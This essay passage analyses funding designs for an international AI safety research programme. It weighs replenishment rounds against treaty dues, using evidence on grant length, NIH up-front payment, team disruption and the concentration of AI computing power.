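As of 2009, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appointed scientists for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It tolerated early failure and let them change direction. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared these scientists with similarly accomplished prize winners who relied on the NIH's shorter, stricter grants.

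The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. That pattern suggests they took more risks. But HHMI also offered more freedom and better feedback, and it chose its scientists carefully, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from the length of the funding.

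Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, report that HHMI has since extended its appointments to seven years. They tried to isolate the effect of length by offering American professors hypothetical grants of random size and duration. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effect was small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% changed the chance that a professor would choose a given research strategy by one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about US$50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

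This is a reason not to assume that a ten-year promise will make research bolder. However, the survey asked professors, whose jobs are relatively safe. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps mainly hurt professors' students and junior staff. Long-term funding may therefore do more to keep a team together than to change what its leader decides to study.

Long grants can also crowd out new ones. The NIH usually pays a grant one year at a time, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, the agency has no legal duty to pay for the later years. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) puts the money awarded this way to new and competing projects at US$2.2 billion, up from US$960 million a year earlier.

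The number of researchers who won an R01 fell from 7,720 to 5,885 in the same year, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Up-front payment was one of several causes. Suppose a funder with US$100 million a year supports 100 projects at US$1 million a year each, and 20 of them end every year. If it starts paying five-year grants in full, it still owes US$80 million to the 80 older projects in the first year. The remaining US$20 million covers only four new grants instead of 20, and the funder does not get back to 20 until the fifth year. A safety programme would avoid this problem if it paid in full from its first year, but it would then start with far fewer projects.

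### Where the comparison with health holds

AI safety research resembles global health in the ways that matter to a finance ministry. Countries that do not pay still benefit, a few governments could provide most of the money, and their parliaments vote on it one year at a time. There is no reason to expect those parliaments to fund a pledge for safety research more readily than a pledge for global health.

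A country with less money can order proportionally fewer vaccines, but a laboratory with 76% of the money for an experiment may get no result. If training and testing a model costs US$10 million, stopping at US$7.6 million can waste everything spent.

A programme with many projects can limit the damage from a shortfall. If it has money for 76% of ten equally expensive experiments, it can finish seven and drop three, which is much better than trimming all ten. But it has to know about the shortfall before it starts the experiments, and it has to choose which ones to drop, whereas the Global Fund could apply one percentage to every grant.

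Teams are harder to replace than experiments. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studied American inventors whose regular collaborators had died young. Eight years later, the survivors' patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The loss came mainly from close-knit teams with experience of working together. Gavi's cuts to its expert staff and partners are therefore a better guide than its smaller vaccine orders to how a funding shortfall would affect a research programme.

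Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and weaker patents after their company went bankrupt, but that those who moved to a new employer together became more productive. If a safety programme failed, another funder could save much of its value by hiring whole teams before they split up.

### Campaigning without a count of lives

When Britain pledged £850 million to the Global Fund, the government told parliament that the money was expected to save up to 1.3 million lives and avert up to 22 million infections, according to Parallel Parliament. That is about £650 per life at the upper estimate. A minister can defend such a figure in a budget dispute, even though it comes from a model.

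Safety research has no comparable number. Its greatest success would be preventing a disaster, but nobody could prove that it had done so. A fund could count the dangerous flaws its researchers found, or test whether their methods still worked on newer models, but experts disagree about which of these results matter most.

Frequent rounds could make this worse by rewarding results that a programme can show within three years. Researchers quoted in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* said that short grants pushed them towards "short term deliverables" and made it hard to continue a line of research, although one thought the pressure was useful. A safety fund would face the same pressure before every conference, and might favour evaluations of current models over theoretical work that could take ten years.

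An AI safety programme can be funded without a measure of its results. Governments have paid for nuclear inspections since 1957 without a count of the bombs those inspections prevented. But the IAEA pays for them mainly from members' dues, so it does not have to persuade its members to renew their support at a conference every three years.

### A few holders of most of the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

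A member that withdraws from a safety programme can therefore take away access as well as money. If a government stops paying the Global Fund, other donors can replace its money and buy the same drugs. If the United States left a safety programme, other members could replace its money but might not be able to replace access to American models and chips. A 22% ceiling on dues limits how much the programme relies on any one member for money, but not for access.

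Conditions would also be harder to refuse. A company could offer researchers its newest model on condition that the company approved their publications, and the researchers might have no alternative. Conditions on money can also make a shortfall larger, as the American matching limit does for the Global Fund.

The concentration can also help. An agreement among two governments and five or six companies would cover most of the capacity. That is far fewer parties than a malaria campaign needs, though they might not agree.

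### Starting soon or lasting longer

Speed is the best argument for replenishment. Governments could start a fund without a treaty, as they did with the Global Fund in less than a year, and each could join when ready. The fund could also take money from philanthropies, which already pay for most safety research outside companies and which a treaty cannot require to contribute. Foundations do respond to replenishment campaigns. In Johannesburg, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation pledged US$135 million to the Global Fund (2025), a significant increase on its earlier pledges.

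Regular rounds would also make donors review the programme. AI is changing so quickly that a plan written today may be obsolete in three years, and a fund with guaranteed income might keep paying for methods that no longer work.

But a programme can review its research without putting everyone's salary at risk. HHMI reviewed the scientists in the 2009 study after five years, and those it dropped had two years to find other support. A safety programme could close a failing project and move the money to another. Private donors also don't need a replenishment, since they can give to a treaty organisation voluntarily. Their money is not necessarily steadier than a government's, especially if it comes from shares in AI companies.

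Supporters of assessment can argue that even in the example's worst year, after the largest member leaves, the programme has US$78 million a year and keeps its staff. It does not have to produce a count of lives saved, and it can pay for necessary work that no donor wants to announce, such as repeating old tests on new models. Members would owe their shares every year unless they left, so researchers could plan beyond the next pledging conference.

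The example counts the ten years from the day dues begin, which leaves out the time governments need to agree on a treaty. If they take four years, as they did with the IAEA, and the largest member stops paying three years after dues begin, the programme collects nothing in the first four years and US$534 million over the full ten. A replenishment fund that opens after one year collects US$641 million over the same period, even with its unpaid pledges and smaller third round. Dues raise more only if the treaty takes less than about two and a half years.

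Giving the work to an organisation that already collects dues would shorten the delay. How much the delay matters depends on when the danger arrives. If it arrives within three years, a treaty would come too late. If it is decades away, steadier funding could justify four years of negotiation, provided other funders kept the existing teams together in the meantime.
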